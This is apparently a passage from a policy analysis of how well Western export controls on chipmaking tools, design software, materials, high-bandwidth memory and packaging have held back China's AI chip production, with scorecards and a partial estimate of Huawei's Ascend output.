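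The only trial of a servicing cutoff has been partial. American toolmakers have had to stop servicing machines at China's advanced factories, and SMIC still produced Huawei's 2023 phone chip. But SMIC kept ASML's and Tokyo Electron's help throughout, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen if all the toolmakers left.

### Which servicing the rules forbid

American companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research are not allowed to service equipment at the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, because their governments allow it.

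The Dutch rules cover servicing indirectly. Klever told parliament in 2024 that companies need a licence to export specially designed parts, software and technology for maintaining controlled machines. Since September 2024 the controlled machines have included older models. On this wording, a company needs a licence to ship a part or transfer know-how, but it doesn't seem to need one for work done by an engineer who already lives in Shanghai. Klever stressed that the government had not decided to refuse the licences.

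Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress in April 2026 because of the gap between the American and Dutch rules. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. It would also have officials list "key chokepoint" equipment every year. According to 虎嗅网's summary, the bill's definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on the manufacturing process, whether provided remotely or in person.

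The versions of the bill differ on servicing, the point that matters most. According to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), the House sponsor kept a countrywide ban on immersion DUV sales but softened the servicing rule. Companies would need a licence to service machines at the listed factories, but officials would no longer have to presume refusal. The text that House members offered in June for the annual defence bill takes the same approach. A Senate text published by Congress instead requires a policy of denying the service licences. Under the House version, a president who wanted good relations with Beijing could approve every application, and the control might change nothing.

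The Dutch government objects to the whole approach. In June Sjoerdsma (2026), the foreign trade minister, told parliament that each country should be responsible for its own laws and that European rules treat all destinations alike and judge every application on its merits. In November he told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill became law. The Dutch also complain that Washington wants its allies to stop selling to China while it still allows powerful American AI chips to go there.

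Bank of America expects a complete ban on sales and servicing to cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%. JPMorgan expects a 10% cut in 2028, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). ASML could probably bear either loss, since companies building AI data centres are driving record demand elsewhere.

CoCom's history includes a warning about forcing allies. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. A ChinaTalk article calls the comparison limited, because Europe saw the pipeline as a matter of its own energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens the sales of a few companies. The distinction is fair, but the Dutch response has still been firm. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs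 on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media report that draws on Reuters, says that Sjoerdsma is working with the European Commission, Germany and France against the bill, and that if it passes he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

In early December 2026 Congress was trying to add the bill to the annual defence act before its holiday recess. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just signalled support for a group of tougher chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The White House told European officials that the initiative came from Congress.

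ASML installed the DUV machines openly and knows where they are, so a service ban would not come too late because of secrecy, as Norway's withdrawal from Leningrad did. But the ban would need the Dutch government, which could refuse to enforce it. It would also be hard to use twice, because a threat to withdraw ASML's staff would have no effect once Chinese engineers had learned to keep the machines running without them.

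### The scorecards

The EUV ratings apply to 2019, when the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared. The ratings for DUV sales apply to September 2023, when Dutch licensing began, and the servicing ratings apply to late 2026, before any general ban.

| | EUV sales | DUV immersion sales | DUV servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | High | Medium | Medium |
| Concentration | High: one seller | Medium: very few makers, but the Dutch license sales | Medium: few sources of key parts, and a Dutch government opposed to a ban |
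| Service dependence | High | Medium to high, disputed | High for parts, lower for labour |
| Absorption | Medium: a prototype, no chips | Medium: skilled use, slow copying | Medium to high |
| Volume | Low: tens of machines | Medium: hundreds | Medium: hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Later | 7 years so far; probably beyond 2030 for mass production | Little delay in use | None yet |
| Fewer | No machines known | Some of the newest models missing; about 343 machines in place | No shortage known |
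| Worse | Chips at least one generation behind | Older models | Not yet |
| Dearer | Yes, through extra steps and lower yield | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effect of the control itself | Large, on quality, quantity and cost | Small, because it came late | Small under present Dutch rules; possibly large under a ban |
| Confidence | High on the missing machines, medium on the cost to China | Medium | Low |

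## Other chipmaking tools, design software and materials

ASML's monopoly has kept EUV machines out of China for as long as chipmakers have used them. The supply of other chipmaking inputs is also concentrated. Three American companies and one Japanese company make most of the machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers. Three vendors sell most of the design software, a handful of Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, and China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths. All of these are easier to copy than an EUV machine, so they help show how much capability concentrated supply can deny on its own.

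### Machines that etch, coat and inspect

Etching machines usually cut the printed pattern into the wafer with a plasma of reactive gas (dry etching). The most precise deposition machines use atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Inspection machines look for defects, and metrology machines check that lines and films have the right size and position. The industry calls inspection and metrology together "process control".

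CSET calculated that in 2024 American companies had 59% of the world market for dry etching tools, Japanese companies 29% and Chinese companies 11%. In deposition tools, American companies had 61%, Japanese companies 15%, Dutch companies 11% and Chinese companies 7%, but Chinese companies had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition tools. The American companies KLA and Applied Materials and Japan's Lasertec lead in process control, according to the market research company Yole Group.

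American controls on more than three dozen types of tool needed only for advanced chipmaking apply to all of China. Many other tools work equally well for old and new chips, and American companies need a licence to sell those only if the buyer is on a blacklist or makes advanced chips. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in 2023. But America's allies mostly have no equivalent of the rule that stops American citizens and companies from helping advanced Chinese factories (Allen and Goldston 2025, *U.S. Allies' Export Controls*).

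Chinese factories bought heavily while they could. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that they spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers, including ASML, in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some of the increase was ordinary expansion, since China was building many factories for older chips. The committee also found that Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, may have moved sales from blacklisted buyers to newer companies that Washington did not blacklist until later.

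Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026, *China Semicap*), analysts at the broker Bernstein, see clearer signs of early buying in inspection tools. KLA's sales in China grew by 28% a year from 2018 to 2024, then fell by several per cent in 2025, although Chinese rivals had taken little of its business. Tokyo Electron's sales grew about twice as fast as Applied Materials' over the same six years, which the analysts attribute to Chinese factories wanting to drop American suppliers first.

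The flash memory maker YMTC is the best example of a Chinese buyer losing American help with these tools. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its factory in October 2022, and Washington blacklisted the company that December. YMTC cut jobs and put off expansion. Yet by early 2025 it was selling flash chips about as dense as its foreign rivals' best, even though making them requires very deep, narrow etching, a speciality of Lam's. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company now wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese but still needs foreign ones for its advanced chips. YMTC kept its American machines and could still buy from Japan, so its recovery doesn't show that it could have managed without foreign toolmakers.

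### How much Chinese toolmakers have replaced

Chinese toolmakers supplied about 6% of their home market in 2020 and 14% in 2023, according to the House committee. Lin and colleagues estimate 16% for 2024 and 21% for 2025. A higher figure that also circulates, 35%, is the Chinese share of installed machines, up from 25% a year earlier. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper article, attributes it to the Chinese research company Jiwei, which put the Chinese share of 2025 purchases at 23% by value.

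The installed figure is hard to believe as a count of every machine in Chinese factories. Even if the total number of machines grew by 15% in 2025 and every new one was Chinese, the Chinese share would have risen only from 25% to just under 35%. The figure may instead count the machines installed during the year, which would fit with the 23% because Chinese machines tend to be cheaper.

Chinese tools have replaced foreign ones most in the production of older chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip* puts the Chinese share of etching tools for older chips at 50% to 60%. Chinese factories adding capacity for advanced chips still prefer Lam, whose sales in China rose by 36% in 2025, mostly because of such customers. Washington doesn't ban most dry etching tools, so these factories could buy them freely. Beijing was informally pressing factories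 to buy half of their new equipment at home, so they would have had little reason to order so much from Lam if Chinese etching tools could do the same work.

The controls seem to have given Chinese toolmakers customers they previously lacked, as Ansgar Baums argued for the Stimson Center. The House committee replies that China was already determined to build its own tools, and that its toolmakers may be unable to absorb any more state money. That reply addresses money, but toolmakers also need factories to try their machines and report problems. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* names the lack of such feedback as the critical barrier to Chinese tools in advanced chipmaking. Public appeals to factories by SMIC's founder and the head of the toolmaker AMEC show that factories still hesitate to try these tools.

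Winning orders is no longer the main difficulty for Chinese toolmakers. *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026) reports that AMEC had orders worth more than 18 billion yuan in mid-2026, with deliveries booked into the first half of 2027. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, warned that shortages of some supplies were straining deliveries. Its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4%, partly because it gave large customers discounts. The shortages may be due more to a worldwide equipment boom than to export controls, but they suggest that restricting parts would be more useful than restricting finished etching machines. The MATCH Act would cover some of these parts, though Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that five EU governments now back Dutch opposition to it.

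### Why inspection is harder to replace than etching

Lin and colleagues estimate that in 2025 Chinese companies supplied 31% of the dry etching tools that China bought and 27% of the deposition tools, but only 10% of the process control tools. There is a similar gap in profits. Skyverse, a Chinese maker of inspection tools, lost 95 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, although it made a profit in the third quarter.

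Part of the explanation is probably technical. An advanced inspection machine has to quickly find flaws a few nanometres wide on an intricately patterned wafer. It therefore needs very good light sources and optics, the lack of which also holds back Chinese lithography. Its software improves with more defect data, and KLA has decades of it from factories all over the world.

Factories also have more reason to distrust a new inspection machine than a new etching machine. Etching involves many steps, some of them easy, so a new supplier can begin with those and let the factory check the result. If an inspection machine misses a fault, the factory may learn of it only when finished chips fail. In an invented example, a machine that processes 1,000 wafers a day starts to damage them. If inspection catches the fault within a day, 1,000 wafers are at risk, but if it goes unnoticed until final testing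 sixty days later, 60,000 are. A discount on the inspection machine can't make up for that. Soviet bloc factories, which lacked good testers, also risked finding faults late.

The gap may not last long. Chinese sales of process control tools grew by 63% in 2025, compared with 37% for dry etching. If that pace continued and the market stayed the same size, the Chinese share of process control would pass etching's present 31% in the third year. Growth usually starts with simpler machines, so the best inspection tools would take longer.

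### Design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell about three-quarters of the world's chip design software, and in 2025 they had more than 70% of the Chinese market. Chinese vendors such as Empyrean have good programs for some jobs, including analogue chips and display panels, but in 2025 they did not offer a complete set for designing the most advanced processors.

Since August 2022, Washington has required export licences for software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the newest manufacturing processes. On 23 May 2025 it began telling vendors that they needed a licence to supply almost any chip design software to China. The requirement also applied to Siemens, because its chip software business is American in origin. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts and told its staff in China to stop sales and services. On 2 July, Washington lifted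 the restriction as part of a trade deal.

Chip designers rent this software, often for about three years at a time, and installed programs usually run until the licence expires. When a vendor withdraws, the designer immediately loses technical support and bug fixes. The larger loss comes when a foundry introduces a new manufacturing process. The foundry supplies files that describe what its machines can make, and works with the vendors to ensure that their programs check designs against those files correctly. An old version can't reliably check a chip for a process newer than the software, and a mistake may appear only when the first wafers come back months later.

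The restrictions lasted forty days, a short interruption in a chip project that may take two years. But Synopsys told investors that September that they had disrupted new chip projects in China, and its revenue from ready-made circuit designs fell. The company had other troubles that quarter, so the episode is weak evidence of what a longer ban would do.

Huawei provides a longer test because it lost normal access to American design software in 2019. It still designed the phone processor that SMIC made for it in 2023, but it must already have had software good enough for anything SMIC could manufacture, because it had designed a more advanced 5-nanometre chip for TSMC to make in 2020. Huawei also announced in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14-nanometre and older chips.

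A software ban would therefore hurt most where a Chinese company can still use a leading foreign foundry. In May 2025, the month of the American order, the phone maker Xiaomi launched a processor made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. A company in that position needs current software, while one that depends on SMIC can use older versions for longer. Lithography controls therefore reduce the effect of a software ban, because they hold back Chinese foundries.

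Design software is also easy to smuggle. CSIS notes that chipmaking machines are heavy and hard to install and maintain, while design programs can probably cross borders undetected. Unlicensed copies come without support, but a designer working on an established manufacturing process may be able to manage without it. China's National University of Defense Technology also bought design tools from Cadence itself, under another name. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over the sales.

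### Photoresist and the Korean precedent

A photoresist's chemistry has to suit the wavelength of the light that prints the pattern, so a resist for one kind of lithography machine won't work in another. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, make most of the advanced kinds. A fund backed by the Japanese state bought JSR in 2024. Japan also dominates the market for the machines that apply and develop the resist. The investor newsletter Weiss Ratings' *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits* puts Tokyo Electron's share at about 91%.

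Japan controls exports of EUV resist, but Chinese factories have no EUV machines to use it in. The DUV resists they need were not among the 23 types of equipment Japan listed in 2023, so Chinese buyers have not yet faced a general ban on them.

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking materials it sold there: EUV resist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. South Korea bought about 90% of its resist from Japan, and its chipmakers feared they would have to stop production, but they didn't. They obtained EUV resist from Belgium, where JSR had a joint venture. The American company DuPont agreed to make it in South Korea, and local companies replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Japan removed the restrictions in March 2023.

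Japan had also begun approving some shipments within weeks, so the Korean factories never faced a complete cutoff. They had friendly alternative suppliers as well, which China might not have if Japan, the United States and Europe acted together.

A joint ban might hurt China quickly because photoresist spoils, often within a year. China could stockpile etching machines for use in the 2030s, but it can't do that with resist. A factory that holds six months' supply and needs 18 months to test and approve a Chinese replacement would face a 12-month gap, however many machines it had bought beforehand. Resist therefore gives its sellers a continuing hold over buyers, as servicing does for machine makers, but without the need to send engineers.

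The threat of a ban on photoresist has already encouraged Chinese substitutes. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists a company in Zhuhai, linked to the toolmaker SiCarrier, that began making chemicals such as photoresist in 2022. A ban would therefore probably work best as a sudden threat in a crisis, and be less effective the longer China had to prepare.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

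China produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, some 60% of its germanium and about 90% of its refined rare earths. Gallium is used in radar, power electronics and lasers, germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses, and rare earths in strong magnets for motors. An AI processor consists mostly of silicon, so a shortage of these materials would affect the car and weapons industries before AI chips. The refining methods are old, and companies elsewhere have used many of them and stopped largely because Chinese producers were cheaper.

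Beijing has used this position mostly to answer American measures:

- In August 2023, ten months after the first broad chip controls, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium.
- On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, whatever the destination.
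- On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, it announced much wider rare earth controls.

Gallium and germanium prices outside China roughly tripled between mid-2023 and late 2025, but American companies' gallium bill was still small. They use about 20 tonnes a year, which would cost $6 million at $300 a kilogram and $20 million at $1,000, less than a tenth of the price of one EUV machine. The US Geological Survey estimated that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its annual output.

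Diversion also weakened the ban. In the five months from December 2024, the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost all of the previous three years combined. Because neither country had been a large source, much of this was probably Chinese material shipped through a third country.

The rare earth licences caused shortages. China's exports of rare earth magnets fell to 1,238 tonnes in May 2025, about a quarter of their level a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its car models in Japan. Exports recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June and more than 6,000 in August, after Beijing began approving more licences.

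That recovery was part of the bargain that ended the American software restriction. American officials had accused China of withholding licences it had promised in talks in Geneva in May, and imposed the software rule partly in response. In June the two sides agreed in London to undo these measures. Beijing therefore got Washington to withdraw a new control about three months after its April order, although it also had tariffs and other matters to bargain with. At the end of October 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend the October rare earth rules and the American affiliates rule for a year. Mineral supplies also became part of the bargaining over AI chip licences.

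The truce has lasted, but through short extensions. In November 2026 Beijing extended the pause on its rare earth curbs by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). It also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The ban on exports to the American military remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). A two-month suspension lets Beijing threaten the same industries again at every round of talks.

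China's restriction of rare earth exports in 2010 suggests why suspending a control may serve Beijing better than keeping it. China held up shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute, and Japan responded by investing in an Australian supplier and cutting the Chinese share of its imports from about 90% to about 60%. Once Chinese material was plentiful again, most other buyers had little reason to pay more elsewhere, and China still refined most of the world's supply when it acted again in 2025. This time the American government has bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, which should make the response harder to reverse.

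The mineral controls created strong pressure within weeks, but no advanced chipmaker is known to have lost a capability because of them. The buyers already knew how to refine gallium or could learn, and mainly needed time and money to restart production. China, by contrast, still has no EUV machine that can make chips. The number of suppliers is therefore a better guide to how much pressure a control can create at first than to how long it will deny a capability.

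### The scorecards

The tool ratings apply to October 2022, the software ratings to May 2025, the photoresist ratings to 2023 and the mineral ratings to April 2025. China is the buyer in every column except the last, where the buyers are the United States and its allies.

| | Etching and deposition tools | Inspection tools | Design software | Photoresist | Gallium, germanium and rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
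| Immaturity | Medium | High for the newest | Medium; high for new processes | Medium | Low |
| Concentration | Medium | Medium to high | High: three vendors | Medium: few makers, but no general ban | High: one government licenses most of the supply |
| Service dependence | Medium | Medium, on thin evidence | Medium; high for new processes | Low, but stocks spoil | Low |
| Absorption | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High, though new plants take years |
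| Volume | Medium: thousands | Medium | Low: one copy can serve many users | High: constant supply | Low for gallium, high for magnets |
| Later | Some delay at YMTC; the newest tools missing | Some of the newest tools missing | Forty days | No delay | Days or weeks for some carmakers |
| Fewer | No overall shortage known | No overall shortage known | Some new projects disrupted | No shortage known | Severe magnet shortage for about two months |
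| Worse | For advanced chips | Where Chinese tools replace KLA's | Not in forty days | No | Little evidence |
| Dearer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Roughly triple for gallium and germanium |
| Effect of the control itself | Moderate, and shrinking | Moderate, probably longer-lasting | Small | None yet; possibly large under a joint ban | Strong bargaining pressure, little lasting denial |
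| Confidence | Medium | Low to medium | Medium on the episode, low on a longer ban | Low | Medium |

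## Contract manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging

A Chinese company can design an AI chip at home, but it would normally buy the logic die (the bare piece of silicon that does the computing), the memory and the packaging abroad. Washington restricted these purchases at different times and to different degrees. Huawei's Ascend processors need all three, so the scarcest one limits their output.

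### Huawei loses its foundry

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, with about 14% of its revenue. The United States blacklisted Huawei that May, but this barely affected its business with TSMC, because foreign companies could still sell Huawei goods that had less than 25% American content. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap. Foreign factories now needed a licence to supply any chip Huawei had designed if they made it with American tools or software, which every advanced foundry uses. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and had 120 days to ship the wafers already in production. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy substitutes from suppliers such as Taiwan's MediaTek. TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended by 14 September.

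Huawei had just designed one of the first 5-nanometre phone processors, the Kirin 9000, and sold phones containing it until its stock ran out. Its phone shipments fell from about 190 million in 2020 to about 35 million in 2021. Part of the drop came from the sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, which Huawei sold because of the chip shortage. By autumn 2022, the market research company Counterpoint Research put Huawei's share of the phone processor market at zero. Huawei was then using chips without 5G that Washington had licensed the American company Qualcomm to sell it.

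Huawei returned in August 2023 with a phone whose processor came from SMIC. The cutoff therefore left it without a new advanced phone chip of its own for three years. The next year's Pura 70 phones had 33 components from China and five from elsewhere, according to CSIS. But Huawei had still not recovered what it had in 2020 by late 2025, when the best process SMIC offered, without EUV, was less dense than the TSMC process used for the Kirin 9000.

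TSMC had also made the first Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in August 2019. SMIC made dies for its successor, the 910B, but most were defective. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had reached about 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so SMIC had gone from about 16 good dies per wafer to about 32. Using wafers for these dies also left fewer for Huawei's phone chips.

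### The dies TSMC made anyway

Huawei then got TSMC to make Ascend dies again. CSIS reports that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million. The House Select Committee on China says "millions", dates the exports to 2023 and 2024, and names the Chinese chip designer Sophgo as the front company. Sophgo has denied any business with Huawei. The trade came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC had already stopped supplying the customer.

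The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies could make 1 million processors. Gregory Allen, an analyst of the chip controls, wrote in March 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. On his figure, the leak equaled nearly four years of Chinese production. Kessler's estimate is among the lowest, but if true capacity were twice as high, the leak would still equal nearly two years of production.

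The order was tiny for TSMC, which ships about 12 million wafers a year. At 60 good dies per wafer, 2 million dies took about 33,000 wafers over two years. Cold War smugglers never filled a large order because they had to collect machines or chips a few at a time. Huawei's intermediaries avoided that problem by ordering directly from the factory. When a buyer needs large volumes, a control works much better against smugglers than against a customer that deceives the foundry.

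A foundry can also learn more about its customers' products than an ordinary exporter can, since it receives the complete design. The rules at the time let it rely heavily on the designer's account of a chip's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers logic chips made on processes of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The bureau now presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted company shows otherwise.

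### Stacking memory

A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 1,024 data connections that each carry at least 9.2 billion bits a second, or about 1,180 gigabytes a second in total (1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8). A standard server memory module has 64 data connections and moves about 50 gigabytes a second. A simple language model has to read all its stored numbers from memory to produce each word of an answer. If those numbers take up 100 gigabytes, four HBM3E stacks can deliver them 47 times a second, while four standard modules can deliver them only twice.

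The stack is hard to make:

1. The factory makes memory dies, drills thousands of tiny holes through each and fills them with copper, so that signals can travel vertically.
2. It tests the dies, throws away the bad ones and grinds the rest thinner than a human hair.
3. It bonds eight, twelve or sixteen of them on top of a base die, which passes data to and from the processor.
4. It tests the finished stack.

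Without the first test, most stacks would fail. If 90% of dies were good and the factory stacked them untested, only 43% (0.9^8) of eight-layer stacks and 28% of twelve-layer stacks would contain no bad die. Testing removes most of this loss, but each round of bonding can still crack a die or miss a connection, and one failure near the top wastes all the good dies below it.

HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) reports that the first stacks from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, have eight layers and about 3,000 vertical connections per layer. About 30% of the dies pass, and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly. These figures come from a small hardware news site and are probably rough, but together they imply an overall yield of 21%, in line with other reports for CXMT. A 70% success rate over eight layers implies a 95.6%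 success rate per layer (0.7^(1/8)). At that rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks and 49% of sixteen-layer stacks would survive, so a maker with a mediocre bonding process falls further behind as the leaders add layers.

Three companies sell almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites Counterpoint's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, which give SK Hynix 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

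### The December 2024 control and the stockpile

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy HBM by itself, even though the United States already restricted the AI chips that use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then restricted memory whose bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of stack area. HBM3E reaches about ten, and even the older HBM2E that Huawei used reaches about four. Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools, as TSMC does, so the rule applies to their Korean factories just as the 2020 rule applied to TSMC's.

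News reports in August 2024 described Huawei and the Chinese search company Baidu stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of export controls. The reports put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% for the first half of that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each.

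SemiAnalysis also described a way around the new rule, which did not cover memory already attached to a processor. A packaging company could use unusually weak solder to mount HBM beside a cheap logic chip, then ship the package to China, where the buyer could heat it and remove the memory. The report concerned a few named companies and relied on SemiAnalysis's own sources, so the scale of the trade is uncertain.

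Huawei needed both the stockpile and the TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that there were 2.9 million of those dies, more than CSIS did. At four stacks per die, they would need 11.6 million stacks, almost all of the 13 million in the stockpile. If Washington had controlled HBM in October 2022 along with the AI chips themselves, many of the dies Huawei got from TSMC would have had no memory. The memory control instead came after Huawei had bought about two years' supply, and had little effect on production in 2025.

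### CXMT's first stacks

By late 2026 the shortage had become severe. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly seeking memory through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times more. In September Huawei and three smaller rivals, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) also reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

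CXMT is China's main hope for making HBM. In the second quarter of 2026 it ranked fourth in the world in revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built, with a 10% share. It began developing HBM3E as early as 2024. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was making small quantities. By late October it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

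About 20% to 30% of CXMT's output met its specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 and would probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3 in June 2022 and of HBM3E in March 2024. CXMT is therefore two and three quarters years behind if its product is classed as HBM3E, as its name suggests, or four and a half years behind if it is classed by performance. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4, in July 2026.

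The embargo on memory can't have caused all of CXMT's lag in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT was already behind before December 2024, and other controls keep it from buying some of the advanced tools its rivals use. But the embargo did give CXMT customers, as other controls seem to have done for Chinese toolmakers. A chip designer that could buy from SK Hynix would have no reason to pay more for slower memory.

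### Packaging, and what the packagers check

Eight stacks of HBM have more than 8,000 data connections to the processor, far too many for the copper tracks of an ordinary circuit board. Advanced packaging provides them through an interposer, a thin slab of silicon covered in fine wiring. The packager places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer, bonds them to it with thousands of microscopic bumps, fills the gaps with resin and mounts the assembly on a larger base. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it destroys good logic dies and memory together.

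Besides TSMC and the foreign assembly companies, Samsung and Intel do this work, and China has capable companies too. JCET is one of the world's three largest assembly companies, Tongfu packages processors for AMD, and SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC helped to found, specialises in the dense connections that AI chips need. The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die, so older lithography machines can print it.

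This is why Washington has controlled packaging less. It restricted some packaging equipment in December 2024, but a broad ban would disrupt a great deal of ordinary trade and deny China little, because Chinese companies can already do most of the work themselves. The American rules have instead used packaging companies as inspectors.

The packager is the first company to handle all the parts of a processor together, so it can count the transistors in the whole. The January 2025 rule treated a chip as harmless if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to press reports, the Ascend 910C has about 53 billion, or 26.5 billion on each of its two dies, so a single die would pass but the finished processor would not.

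The rule gave a foundry three ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is an AI chip. It could work for a designer that the US government had approved or authorised, package the chip itself and vouch for it, or send it to an approved packager that would verify the count. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade newspaper article, 24 packagers have this approval, six of them Korean. Small designers without their own approval were the main users of the packager route.

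In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed two of these routes to many designers. The Bureau no longer accepts the word of a foundry or an approved packager if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country on the American lists of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the approved-designer route. According to 이, the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia, dividing an AI chip into pieces that fall below the threshold, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

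If a Singaporean start-up wants Samsung to make a car chip with 5 billion transistors, either the start-up must first get American approval or Samsung needs a licence. Before November, an approved packager could count the transistors and ship the chip without a licence. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December, only six weeks after the new rule took effect. Korean foundries and packagers may lose honest customers as a result.

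The rule also has a gap because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the route open to a foundry depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A front company in a country that the rule does not list can still use a packager's verification if it hides its Chinese owner well enough. Earlier in 2026, the House committee had also warned that it was unclear whether a foundry could ship unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without any of these checks, including the packager's transistor count. The committee says Huawei got its dies this way.

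### How many Ascend processors a year

These facts allow a rough estimate of how many Ascend processors Huawei can make in a year under late-2026 conditions. The unit is a processor like the 910C, with two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Most of the published figures date from 2025, and some gaps have to be filled with assumptions.

The low figure for logic dies is 500,000, enough for 250,000 two-die processors. It is based on a Financial Times report that Huawei planned to make 100,000 two-die 910Cs and 300,000 one-die 910Bs in 2025. The high figure comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some already in stock, which would make 800,000 processors. A middle figure of 1 million dies would make 500,000.

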